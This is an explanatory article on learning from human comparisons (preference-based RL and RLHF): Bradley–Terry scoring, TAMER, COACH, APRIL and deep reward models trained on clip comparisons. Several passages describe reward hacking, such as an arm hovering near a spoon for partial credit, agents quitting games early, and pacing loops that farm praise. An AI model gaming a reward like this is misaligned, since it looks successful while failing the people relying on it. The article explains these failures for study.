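# Learning from human comparisons in robotics and language models: how the methods developed and where they fall short

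## How a machine learns from the answer to "which is better?"

Learning from human comparisons is a way of training robots, language models and other AI systems. People look at two examples of what a system did and pick the better one. A program turns many such picks into a rule that scores behaviour, and the system then practises until it scores well. Engineers use the method for tasks where people can recognise good work but can't easily write a formula for it.

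The machine practises by reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. Both names for the method in the literature come from this term. The older, preference-based reinforcement learning, refers to learning from relative judgments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) treats the later name, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as the wider term because it also covers ratings, corrections and comments in ordinary language.

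### A spoon above a hot pan

In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) studied feedback given in words. They put a small robot arm in front of a kitchen scene, with a spoon hanging on the wall above a pan on the stove, and told participants that something was cooking in the pan. The arm was meant to fetch the spoon without passing over the pan, at whatever speed the person watching liked.

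At each moment the robot's state consists of a camera image and 22 numbers describing the position of its body. The robot responds with an action, here seven numbers that move the arm and the gripper. The rule that picks an action for each state is called the policy, and it is usually a neural network. The record of states and actions from one attempt at the spoon is a trajectory, and a short piece of a trajectory is a segment or clip. A reward function scores behaviour with a number, higher for better. For a robot it normally scores every step, and the score of the trajectory is the sum.

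Writing a reward function by hand is hard because the engineer has to weigh competing goals against each other. Yang and colleagues described trajectories by the gripper's speed, its distance from the pan and its success with the spoon. An engineer could build a reward from the same quantities, but the spoon hangs above the pan, so the arm has to approach the pan to reach it. If the penalty for nearness to the pan is too large, the arm scores best by never moving, and if it is too small, the arm takes the short way across. Finding a good setting in between means deciding how many centimetres of clearance a second of delay is worth, which most people don't know. The right setting may also vary between people, since some may prefer a slower robot.

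Rewarding the arm only when the spoon is in its gripper also fails, because an untrained arm's random movements hardly ever end that way, so it has almost nothing to learn from. The standard remedy is to give partial credit for getting near the spoon. But then an arm that hovers beside the spoon collects credit at every step, and if the trial ends when the spoon comes off its hook, hovering can earn more than fetching it. Kaufmann and colleagues call this reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in the reward formula and earns a high reward for something nobody wanted. Their examples include agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards.

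The difficulty is worse for text. A language model also has a policy, which chooses the next piece of text given everything so far. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots, and asks which is better. A reader can form an opinion within seconds, but it is much harder to write a formula for the quality of goldfish poems.

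The solution is to learn the reward function from people's judgments. The learned function, usually a neural network, is called a reward model.

### What a person can tell the machine

A person can pass a judgment on to a robot in many ways. They could take the controls and fetch the spoon, giving the robot a demonstration to copy. This requires someone who can do the task well with a robot's arm, and Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. The person could instead watch one attempt and rate it, say 6 out of 10. To rate another attempt consistently an hour later, they would have to remember what a 6 looked like.

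In a pairwise comparison, the person (the annotator) watches two attempts and picks the better one. Yang and colleagues point out that this conveys little information, at most one bit per answer, the same as a yes or no. A ranking of several attempts conveys more. Four attempts can be ordered in 24 ways, so a full ranking conveys up to about 4.6 bits, but the annotator has to keep all four in mind.

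Annotators can also correct the robot physically, by pushing its moving arm away from the pan, or in words. An instruction such as "move farther from the stove" specifies which aspect of the motion to change, whereas the robot would have to infer this from a choice between two attempts. But a program must first learn what such words mean in terms of motion.

These kinds of feedback work well together. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, it is common to start a reward model from demonstrations, even bad ones, and then refine it with judgments from people who only watch.

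### From choices to scores

A comparison says which attempt won and nothing about the margin. To get from there to numbers, one needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all the work on comparisons uses the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that attempt A has a score r_A and attempt B a score r_B, and that an annotator usually, though not always, picks the one with the higher score:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

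Here exp(r) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. If A has a score of 3 and B a score of 2, exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(2) about 7.4. The probability that A is preferred is 20.1 divided by their sum, 27.5, which is 73 per cent. If A's score rises to 4, so that the difference is 2, the probability becomes 88 per cent. With equal scores it is 50 per cent.

There are many justifications for using exponentials in the Bradley–Terry formula. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects a large number of them, and the easiest to follow is one it traces to the statistician I. J. Good in 1955. Suppose people prefer A to B at odds of about 2.7 to 1, which is 73 per cent, and prefer B to C at the same odds. A simple rule for A against C is to multiply the two odds, which gives about 7.4 to 1, or 88 per cent. If odds always multiply in this way,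 the Bradley–Terry formula follows. Real people's preferences may not follow this rule, and some patterns of preference can't be represented by giving each option a single score.

The underlying idea comes from psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of a handwriting specimen. He started from the fact that an observer who judges the same pair twice may give different answers. He explained this by supposing that each specimen produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the observer picks whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. The closer together the typical values are, the more often the fluctuations reverse the order.

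How often an observer picks each specimen therefore reveals the distance between them. In Thurstone's simplest case, where all impressions fluctuate equally, if an observer picks the first specimen 84 per cent of the time, the two are about 1.4 units apart, where one unit is the typical size of the fluctuation. The measurement depends on the observer being inconsistent, because someone who picked the first specimen every time would show that it was ahead but not by how much.

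Thurstone thought it safe to pool the judgments of many people only if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features. This caveat matters for modern data sets, which routinely pool judgments from annotators who want different things.

Hamilton and colleagues credit the formula with exponentials to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1928 to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, and it was named after them. In September of that year, Bradley addressed a meeting of biometricians and horticulturalists on taste testing, a related practical interest, in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste & Quality Evaluation*. Mathematically, Thurstone's model and Bradley and Terry's differ only in the curve that turns a score difference into a probability. Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted results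 are usually very similar.

### Fitting the scores

Training works backwards from the recorded answers to the unknown scores. A reward model starts out giving more or less arbitrary scores, and training adjusts it until its scores, when put into the formula, fit the recorded answers.

The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss. For one recorded answer it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the annotator actually chose. Lambert derives the usual compact form by dividing the top and bottom of the Bradley–Terry formula by the exponential of the chosen item's score:

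loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The loss is small when a confident prediction is correct and large when it is wrong. The table shows the loss for one pair, calculated with natural logarithms. The last column is for a hypothetical case in which annotators judged the pair 100 times and chose A 73 times.

| r_A − r_B | Predicted chance of choosing A | Loss if the annotator chose A | Loss if the annotator chose B | Average loss over the 100 answers |
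|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.86 |

The average is lowest at a difference of 1, where the predicted 73 per cent matches people's actual choices. A model that put A further ahead would do slightly better on the 73 answers and much worse on the other 27.

If all 100 annotators had chosen A, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened, and no finite gap would minimise it. Hamilton and colleagues give the condition that rules this out for a table of separate items: however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. Data for reward models seldom take this form, since annotators may see a given pair only once. The network has to generalise from similar pairs, but it can also memorise individual answers. Lambert notes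 that the most common precaution is to train on the data for a single pass.

The loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score turns 3 against 2 into 103 against 102, but the difference is still 1 and the prediction is still 73 per cent, so the two sets of scores could not be distinguished by any number of comparisons. Thurstone had the same problem and arbitrarily chose one specimen as the zero of the scale. A high score therefore doesn't mean a trajectory is good. Even if both attempts at the spoon went straight over the pan, the reward model will still learn to score one higher than the other.

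Doubling every score, by contrast, turns a difference of 1 into 2 and raises the predicted probability from 73 to 88 per cent, a change that can be tested against the recorded answers. The gaps between scores therefore depend on how often annotators disagree with each other or with themselves.

Once the reward model is ready, reinforcement learning trains the policy to score well on it. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the general procedure as a loop in which the system produces behaviour, annotators answer questions about some of it, the system refits the reward model to the enlarged set of answers, and the policy trains against the new version. Annotators need to judge only some of the behaviour because the reward model can score any number of attempts that no person has watched. Relying on those scores is risky because the policy soon produces behaviour unlike anything the annotators compared.

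### Are comparisons easier than scores?

The usual argument for comparisons, which Kaufmann and colleagues make in roughly these terms, is that people find them easier to give than numerical scores and answer more consistently. One reason for the consistency is that annotators use numerical scales differently. If a harsh annotator rates two attempts at 4 and 6 and a generous one rates them at 7 and 9, their scores differ, but both prefer the second attempt. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) lists such habits among the calibration problems that comparisons avoid, along with biases that drift over time.

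Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested the two methods directly with a variety of tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Comparisons contained less noise per answer than scores and were typically faster to collect, but they also typically carried less information. They gave more accurate estimates only on tasks where their noise was low enough to make up for the missing information. The later mathematical analysis in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* reaches a similar conclusion. With enough answers, the better choice depends on how noisy each kind of answer is, and collecting more doesn't change it.

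Direct comparisons and scores may not measure the same thing. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reports a reanalysis of six Mechanical Turk experiments in which some people compared items directly and others gave scores, which the researchers converted into comparisons. The evidence of a difference between the two was stronger for the more subjective tasks, such as judging taglines or search results. This is suggestive at best, because the strength of the evidence also depends on the amount of data, and the experiments ranged from 388 to 1,000 responses. Still, a difference would matter because subjective tasks are the ones for which people want a reward model.

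Annotators can also be consistent but wrong, as when the same flattering answer misleads them all. For robot motion and long passages of text, the claim that comparisons are easier and more consistent is best treated as a hypothesis and checked against what happened when researchers began to rely on it.

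## 2008–2016: from ratings to the first comparisons on robots

Before researchers asked people to compare a robot's attempts at a task, they asked them to praise or scold the robot while it worked. One such system was TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), first published in 2008. A trainer watches the agent, which is the robot or program that learns, and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), the agent fits a model that predicts the trainer's signal for any action in any state, then takes the action with the highest predicted signal.

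An ordinary reinforcement learner adds up all the rewards it expects, but a TAMER agent considers only the trainer's next signal. Knox and Stone reasoned that a trainer who disapproves of a move in Tetris has already considered the trouble it will cause later, so the agent doesn't have to. Adding up the signals can also lead to reward hacking. If a trainer praises a robot for each step towards a door and ignores its steps back, the robot can collect the most praise by walking back and forth. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, call such loops positive reward cycles.

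Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris by giving them feedback. By the third game of the run that counted, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average. A standard learning algorithm that Knox and Stone tried themselves reached about 30 after hundreds of games, so human feedback made learning much faster. But most trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they didn't think the agent could get any better, and the agents remained far behind the best automatic methods, which clear hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

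### Late signals and shifting standards

One difficulty was telling which action a signal referred to. Knox and Stone's second task was Mountain Car, in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough momentum to climb out. The agent acted about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that nobody can respond in less than 0.2 seconds, so they spread each signal evenly over the period from 0.6 to 0.2 seconds before the key press. Roughly three actions therefore shared the credit or blame, even if the trainer had only one in mind.

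A deeper problem is that the trainer's standards may change. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers expect more as the agent improves, but they hadn't tested this. MacGlashan and colleagues later studied a related question using a virtual dog that had to cross a grid to a yellow square without stepping on green ones. They told participants on Mechanical Turk that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. In the first two rounds, a bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog detoured around them, and a good dog took the shortest safe path. In the third round, every dog made the detour. After each step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward).

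Everyone saw the same first step of the detour, but whether they rewarded or punished it depended on what the dog had been doing before. People who had watched a bad dog gave the step 9.8 on average, those who had watched an alright dog gave it −18.3, and those who had watched a good dog gave it −10.8.

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed to model such signals with a quantity from reinforcement learning, the advantage function:

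A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as usual, and V(s) is the total it can expect if it acts as usual from state s onward. Suppose the path through the green squares gives a total reward of 2, the detour 5 and the shortest safe path 10. The detour then has an advantage of 3 for a dog that always walks through the green squares, −5 for a dog that always takes the shortest safe path, and 0 for a dog that always makes the detour.

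The zero doesn't fit the experiment well, since people who had watched an alright dog clearly disapproved when it repeated its detour, presumably because it still wasn't taking the shortest path. People seem to judge an action partly against the agent's habits and partly against the goal.

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, doesn't model the trainer. Each signal makes recent actions more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to its size. Once the agent has adopted an action, that action's advantage is zero, so the agent keeps it even if the trainer stops praising it. TAMER lacks this property, and MacGlashan and colleagues describe a robot trial in which a TAMER agent unlearned a behaviour as a result. They used COACH to teach five behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that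 made a decision every 33 milliseconds.

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) analysed COACH under three kinds of feedback and found that it could behave sub-optimally with each, including feedback that follows the advantage function. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for all three.

Comparisons ease both difficulties. The person can judge a whole attempt after it ends, so her reaction time doesn't matter. She compares it with another attempt the program showed her, so there is no doubt about what she judged it against. But researchers began using comparisons with robots years before the experiment with the dogs, and for a different reason.

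### Robots that nobody could program or demonstrate

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, wanted to train swarms of many small, possibly unreliable robots to achieve something together. The designer of a swarm knows what the swarm should do but not what each robot should do. Akrour and colleagues compare the problem to designing an ant's behaviour so that the colony completes a given task. The designer therefore can't write a reward function for a single robot. She also can't demonstrate the right behaviour, because she doesn't know it and could hardly take the place of one robot in a swarm.

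Simulation is of limited help. Its cost grows faster than the size of the swarm, and real robots differ from one another because of manufacturing tolerances. The expert can, however, watch two attempts and say which came closer to what she wanted. The method of Akrour and colleagues relies on this alone and repeats four steps:

1. The robot runs a policy for a fixed time and logs its sensor and motor readings.
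2. The expert ranks this run against the earlier ones.
3. The program uses the ranking to fit an estimate of how good any run is.
4. The robot searches for a policy that does better on the estimate, and shows it to the expert.

For the estimate, the program needs a description of each run. It groups similar sensor and motor readings into clusters, such as "wall close on the left, turning right", and records what fraction of the run the robot spent in each. This gives a list of fractions μ. The estimated quality is a weighted sum, w · μ, in which each cluster has a weight that says how much time spent there contributes to a good run. The program chooses the weights by solving

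minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ_ij, subject to w · μ_i − w · μ_j ≥ 1 − ξ_ij and ξ_ij ≥ 0

for every pair in which the expert ranked run i above run j. The constraint asks the better run to lead by at least 1, and ξ_ij is the amount by which it falls short. The constant C sets the price of falling short. The term ½‖w‖² keeps the weights small, since otherwise the program could produce a lead of 1 from any tiny difference by scaling everything up. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this formula contains no probabilities. It treats a ranking that doesn't fit as an error to be kept small, where Bradley–Terry would expect a certain number of surprising answers.

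In the fourth step, the robot makes seven random variations of its policy, runs them, keeps the best according to the estimate, and starts again from that one. In one experiment it did this ten times between questions, or about 70 runs that the expert did not have to watch. The robot also gets a bonus for behaving unlike any earlier run. Without the bonus, the estimate would not reward exploration, because a cluster that no ranked run has visited has a weight of zero.

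Akrour and colleagues tested the method on a robot in a maze. Its policy was a small neural network with 121 parameters, and its eight infrared sensors reached only 6 centimetres, so it could not tell apart places far from a wall. On average over 41 trials, the robot reached the goal after the expert had seen 39 policies. When the expert had to judge every candidate, with no learned estimate to filter out the bad ones, it took 140 policies.

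In a second experiment, two robots running the same policy had to explore an arena while staying near each other. Most policies let the robots wander apart, so useful behaviour was rare. The learned estimate made training about 10 times faster, although the paper does not report how many rankings were used for this task.

The results depended heavily on how the runs were described. When the program tried to estimate quality from the network's 121 numbers instead of the time spent in each cluster, it learned very little and the speed-up in the maze disappeared. A slight change to a network can make a robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle, which changes the rest of the run.

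These results come only from a simulator, used for reproducibility, although the method was meant to avoid simulators. The "expert" was a rule that preferred whichever run got closer to the goal or reached it sooner, so the figure of 39 applies to a judge who never gets tired or makes a mistake.

### Which behaviour to show next

A year later, the same researchers tried to learn more from each question. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) replaced the bonus for unusual behaviour with a calculation of how useful the expert's answer would be. After a few rankings, many sets of weights still fit the expert's answers. Some rate a new candidate above the best run so far, and others rate it below. The calculation, called the expected utility of selection, takes the value of the better run under each set of weights and averages these values.

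Suppose the best run so far is worth 5 under all remaining sets of weights. A cautious candidate is worth 5.5 under all of them, while a risky one is worth 9 under half of them and 1 under the other half. The robot should show the expert the risky candidate. If she likes it, the robot has a run worth 9, and if she doesn't, it keeps the one worth 5. That averages 7, compared with 5.5 for the cautious candidate, even though the risky candidate itself is worth only 5 on average.

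Averaging over all possible weights takes too much computation, so APRIL uses one representative set of weights for each possible answer. Akrour and colleagues tested it on Mountain Car and on a simulated cancer treatment in which the policy sets the drug dose. They compared it with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's demonstration. Without demonstrations, APRIL matched the performance of inverse reinforcement learning on both tasks after about 15 rankings. Each ranking was a single judgment of whether the new run was better than the previous best.

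The experiments don't show how much of this was due to the choice of questions, because they didn't include the 2011 method. In a separate test on artificial data, using the calculation to choose questions worked well, but random choice caught up as the number of weights grew. Later work on robots examined in much more detail which questions to ask.

### A policy, a preference relation or a utility function

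*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) sorts the methods by what the program learns from the comparisons. It can learn a policy directly, a preference relation that predicts which of two options a person would prefer, or a utility function, such as a reward model, that gives each option a score.

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) learned a policy directly. As Wirth and colleagues describe it, their program keeps a probability for every policy it considers. When the expert prefers one trajectory to another, policies that tend to produce trajectories like the preferred one become more probable. The program converts distances between trajectories into probabilities of preference using the bell curve, as in Thurstone's model, which allows for mistakes by the expert. To choose a question, the program can look for two policies that behave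 very differently, or for the pair of trajectories whose comparison is expected to change the probabilities most. The method's weakness is that it measures likeness by ordinary geometric distance, which works poorly when a state consists of many numbers. For example, two camera images of the same scene can differ in almost every pixel.

Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, learned a preference relation. They objected that numerical rewards are arbitrary, citing an earlier study of cancer treatment that assigned a reward of −60 to a patient's death. From a given state, their program tries each available action and then follows the current policy to the end. It compares the outcomes, learns to rank the actions for each state, and repeats the process with a new policy that always takes the top-ranked action.

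Fürnkranz and colleagues also allowed for pairs that can't be ranked. If one treatment leaves a smaller tumour and the other has milder side effects, a doctor may decline to call either better. A utility function can't express this, because it assigns each treatment a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. In their version of the cancer task, Akrour and colleagues avoided the issue by having the artificial expert add tumour size and toxicity together.

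Despite this limitation, most researchers chose utility functions. Of the 15 entries in the survey's overview, 11 learn a utility function and each alternative accounts for two, though some entries cover several papers by the same group. Like any reward model, a utility function can score trajectories that nobody has judged, whereas one of the methods that learn a policy directly needs new comparisons for every new pair of policies.

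A drawback of comparing whole trajectories is that the program has to work out which part the expert was responding to. If she prefers one run of 2,000 steps to another, the reason may lie in a few steps or in all of them. Wirth and colleagues call this the temporal credit assignment problem. It is a larger version of TAMER's difficulty with late signals.

### Improving a path instead of choosing one

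A user who sees a robot arm carry a glass of water over a laptop knows what is wrong and may be able to fix it. *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) uses such corrections. According to the survey, the robot proposes several trajectories, and the user either re-ranks them or supplies a new one. The new trajectory doesn't have to be ideal. The program treats it only as better than what the robot proposed, so the correction serves as a comparison between the two.

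The program describes each trajectory by a list of features ψ and scores it with weights θ. After each correction it updates the weights:

θ_new = θ_old + α (ψ_corrected − ψ_proposed)

where α sets the size of the step. In the example of the spoon above the pan, suppose the robot proposes a path that passes 5 centimetres from the pan and the user moves it to 9 centimetres without changing the speed. The difference is 4 for clearance and 0 for speed. With α at 0.1, the weight on clearance goes up by 0.4 and the weight on speed stays where it was. A choice between two unrelated paths would probably have changed both.

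Jain and colleagues set up 35 tasks, such as moving a knife near a person or a heavy object near a fragile one. An expert rated 2,100 trajectories from 1 to 5 to check the learned scores. After 20 rounds of feedback, the program's top-ranked trajectory scored between 0.78 and 0.93 for agreement with these ratings, depending on the type of task, with 1 being perfect. However, Wirth and colleagues note that the feedback in this evaluation consisted only of picking the best of five trajectories. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the learning rule than for corrections as a kind of feedback.

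### Small problems and simulated experts

Judging by the survey's 15 entries, reinforcement learning from comparisons almost certainly developed around control problems. The earliest entry is a 2010 system by Zucker and colleagues for moving over terrain, which used judgments about single states instead of whole trajectories. A paper by Akrour and colleagues and an early version of the one by Fürnkranz and colleagues followed in 2011, both in the same conference volume. Only one entry, from 2012, concerns dialogue between people and machines, and it derived its comparisons from numerical ratings. The others deal with robots, simulated vehicles and pendulums, games and medical treatment. Some of the tools came from other fields. The 2011 fitting method is closely related to one for ranking search results, and APRIL's calculation came from research on online recommendations.

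The work remained small in scale, partly because most programs computed their scores as a weighted sum of features that someone had picked in advance. Jain and colleagues needed a list of features for their trajectories, and a program that learned to evaluate chess positions from annotated games used just 15 features, along with 2.12 million comparisons. If the list leaves out something people care about, more comparisons won't add it. Akrour and colleagues avoided picking features by hand, but the number of clusters in their method grows exponentially as the clusters become finer.

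The tasks were mostly textbook exercises, such as Mountain Car or balancing a pole, and 5 to 40 comparisons were typically enough. Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could compare trajectories with different starting points, because the expert might prefer one only because it started from a better position. They also could not say which method was best, since researchers changed the details of the tasks from paper to paper.

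Above all, few of these experiments involved people. In nearly all the textbook tasks, a program calculated the numerical reward of two trajectories and reported the one with the higher reward as the expert's preference. This tests whether an algorithm can recover a reward from comparisons when one exists, but not whether people find comparisons easy or answer consistently. Kupcsik and colleagues (2015) were an exception. They trained a real robot arm to hand a bottle to a person who was sitting, standing or running. The arm improved steadily, but according to the survey, it is unclear how many comparisons it needed.

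In 2017, Christiano and colleagues removed the need for hand-picked features by training deep neural networks on comparisons of short clips. This required several hundred comparisons or more. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) calls their approach "TAMER-inspired" because, like TAMER, it fits a model to a person's judgments and lets the agent learn from that model.

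## 2017: comparing short clips to train deep networks

By 2017, deep neural networks, which have several layers and learn their own features, could learn to play video games from the image on the screen. But they needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, too much for a person to watch and give the step-by-step feedback that trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), researchers from the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind tried to use only a few hours of human comparisons. They trained simulated robots and agents that played Atari video games.

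### Three processes running at once

The method uses two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, and three processes that run in parallel:

1. The policy controls the robot or plays the game. The reward model scores every step, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect a higher total.
2. The program cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the recordings and shows them to a person. She picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers that she can't tell.
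3. The program refits the reward model to the answers, and the policy carries on with the new scores.

The person compares whole clips, but training the policy requires a score for every step. Christiano and colleagues therefore added up the scores of the steps in each clip and put the two totals into the Bradley–Terry formula.

A person's choice between two clips doesn't show which step mattered. But if clips in which the agent's ship gets shot usually lose, whatever else happens in them, the network fits the choices best by giving low scores to the steps that show the hit. An Atari clip has only 25 steps, so far fewer steps could explain a choice than in a complete run of 2,000. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, which trains the network to give the two clips similar total scores. The program discards pairs that the person couldn't compare.

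Clips from the middle of a run almost never start from the same position, a problem earlier methods had not solved. Christiano and colleagues dealt with it by instructing annotators to pick the clip in which better things happen and to ignore how the agent got there, including how many lives it had left.

### Additions to the basic formula

The researchers trained three reward models, known together as an ensemble. Each model learned from its own random resample of the answers, in which some answers appeared more than once and others not at all. The program put the three models' scores on the same scale and averaged them. To keep the models from memorising individual answers, it also set aside about 37 per cent of the answers for each model as a check. When the loss on these answers rose too far above the loss on the rest, the program increased a penalty on large network weights.

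Christiano and colleagues also allowed for slips. In the Bradley–Terry model, mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap between two clips grows, but people sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the right answer is. The researchers therefore assumed that annotators answer at random 10 per cent of the time:

P_used = 0.9 P + 0.05

Here P is the Bradley–Terry probability, and 0.05 is half of the 10 per cent, because a random answer picks each clip half the time. Suppose one clip scores 6 more than the other and the annotator picks the lower-scoring one by mistake. The plain formula gives this answer a probability of 0.25 per cent and a loss of 6.0. With the allowance, the probability can't fall below 5 per cent, so the loss can't exceed 3.0 and a single mistake distorts the scores less.

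The program also used the ensemble to choose which pairs to show. For every pair it showed, it drew ten candidates, had each reward model predict the answer, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the three models give the first clip a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being preferred, at least two of those estimates are wrong, and a person's answer will help to correct them. When all three give it 50 per cent, the two clips may just be about equally good. Christiano and colleagues called this method a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be, as APRIL did.

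### Eight robots and seven games

All the benchmark tasks came with a reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to measure its progress. They also blacked out the score in the Atari games, and they stopped ending a robot's run when it fell over, because an early end would have revealed that falling was bad. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and took 3 to 5 seconds per answer. For comparison, the researchers trained some agents on artificial answers, which a program calculated from the hidden reward, and others directly on that reward.

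The eight robot tasks included making a one-legged robot hop to the right and moving an arm towards a dot. With 700 answers, the agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward on all eight tasks. With 1,400 artificial answers, they did slightly better. The researchers suggest that this is because a learned reward also gives credit for behaviour that usually comes before success, so the agent gets useful signals earlier. Human answers ranged from half as useful as artificial ones to equally useful, depending on the task. The exception was a four-legged robot called Ant, for which human answers worked clearly better, apparently because annotators were told to prefer an upright robot.

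Each result with human answers comes from a single run, while the other curves average five runs for the robots and three for the games. Results also varied more from run to run when training used a learned reward instead of the true one. Small differences between the results with human and artificial answers are therefore weak evidence, and even the result for Ant could be partly due to chance. For two of the eight robot tasks, one of the researchers gave the answers instead of a contractor.

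The seven Atari games were harder, and people gave 5,500 answers for each. In most games, training on human answers worked about as well as training on the same number of artificial ones, or slightly worse. It often worked about as well as training on 40 per cent fewer artificial answers. In Space Invaders and Breakout, even artificial answers never worked as well as the true reward.

The worst failure with human answers was in Qbert, where the player hops between blocks to change their colour. The agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), the researchers' announcement of the work, says the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout. This is blunter than the paper, which emphasises that agents trained on artificial answers improved substantially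 at Breakout.

In the racing game Enduro, by contrast, an agent trained on human comparisons beat one that the same algorithm had trained on the game's score. An agent that drives at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so it learns little from the score, but annotators preferred clips in which the agent was merely catching up. However, a different standard algorithm does about as well from the score alone.

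### A backflip from 900 answers

The method is meant for tasks that have no reward function. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips and land upright, using 900 comparisons of short clips that took less than an hour to make. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice in the meantime. The researchers also wrote a reward function by hand, which took two hours. It multiplied the speed of the backward roll by a factor that grew with the robot's height and two other quantities. The robot learned to flip with this function too, but less elegantly.

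With 800 answers, a two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300, an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars instead of overtaking them, though changes in the background confused it. The researchers gave all these answers themselves and judged the results by eye, so the evidence that non-experts can teach a machine comes only from the benchmark tasks. An independent public reproduction of the method, *learning from human preferences*, includes an Enduro agent that learned the same behaviour from human answers.

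Later researchers needed far fewer answers. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) taught the same robot to do a backflip with 50 answers, again their own. The robot first practised moving in as many different ways as possible, so that the first clips were worth comparing. Whenever the reward model changed, the program rescored all the robot's past experience so that the policy could keep learning from it.

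### Which parts mattered

Christiano and colleagues then changed or removed one part of the method at a time, using artificial answers throughout. In one test, they fitted the reward model to the true total reward of each clip instead of to comparisons. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, even though the exact totals contained more information and no errors. This is probably because rewards vary greatly in size. If three clips have totals of 2, 3 and 300, a model trained to predict the totals reduces its error most by fitting the 300, and may never learn to distinguish 2 from 3. On Atari, the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, which removes this problem, and neither method was consistently better.

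A program produced both the comparisons and the scores in this test, so it doesn't show that comparisons are easier for people. The researchers wrote that they used comparisons mainly because people were much more consistent with them than with scores, but they published no measurements of that consistency.

If annotators had compared single frames instead of clips, the robots would have needed far more comparisons to do equally well. Longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame. Annotators needed a moment to understand any clip, so very short ones saved little time, while for longer ones the time grew roughly in line with the length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which time grew this way.

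Choosing questions by disagreement gave mixed results, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found that it did not improve results and slowed training, so they dropped the ensemble and chose questions at random. In *PEBBLE*, it helped a four-legged robot but not two simpler ones. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) still uses it in every experiment because of favourable results from 2021.

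### Starting from demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues wanted to fix two weaknesses of comparisons. An agent that starts by acting at random produces clips that are much alike, and a person comparing clips conveys only a few hundred bits per hour. They therefore had an expert game tester play each game three to nine times. The policy first learned to imitate these demonstrations and then improved through comparisons. In some runs, the program also generated comparisons automatically by pairing clips of the expert with clips of the early agent and marking the expert's as better.

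They tested this on nine Atari games, mostly with artificial answers. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the games, and demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level. Demonstrations helped most in games where rewards are hard to find, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where agents made no progress from comparisons alone. In Enduro, demonstrations hurt performance because the expert played worse than the agents eventually did.

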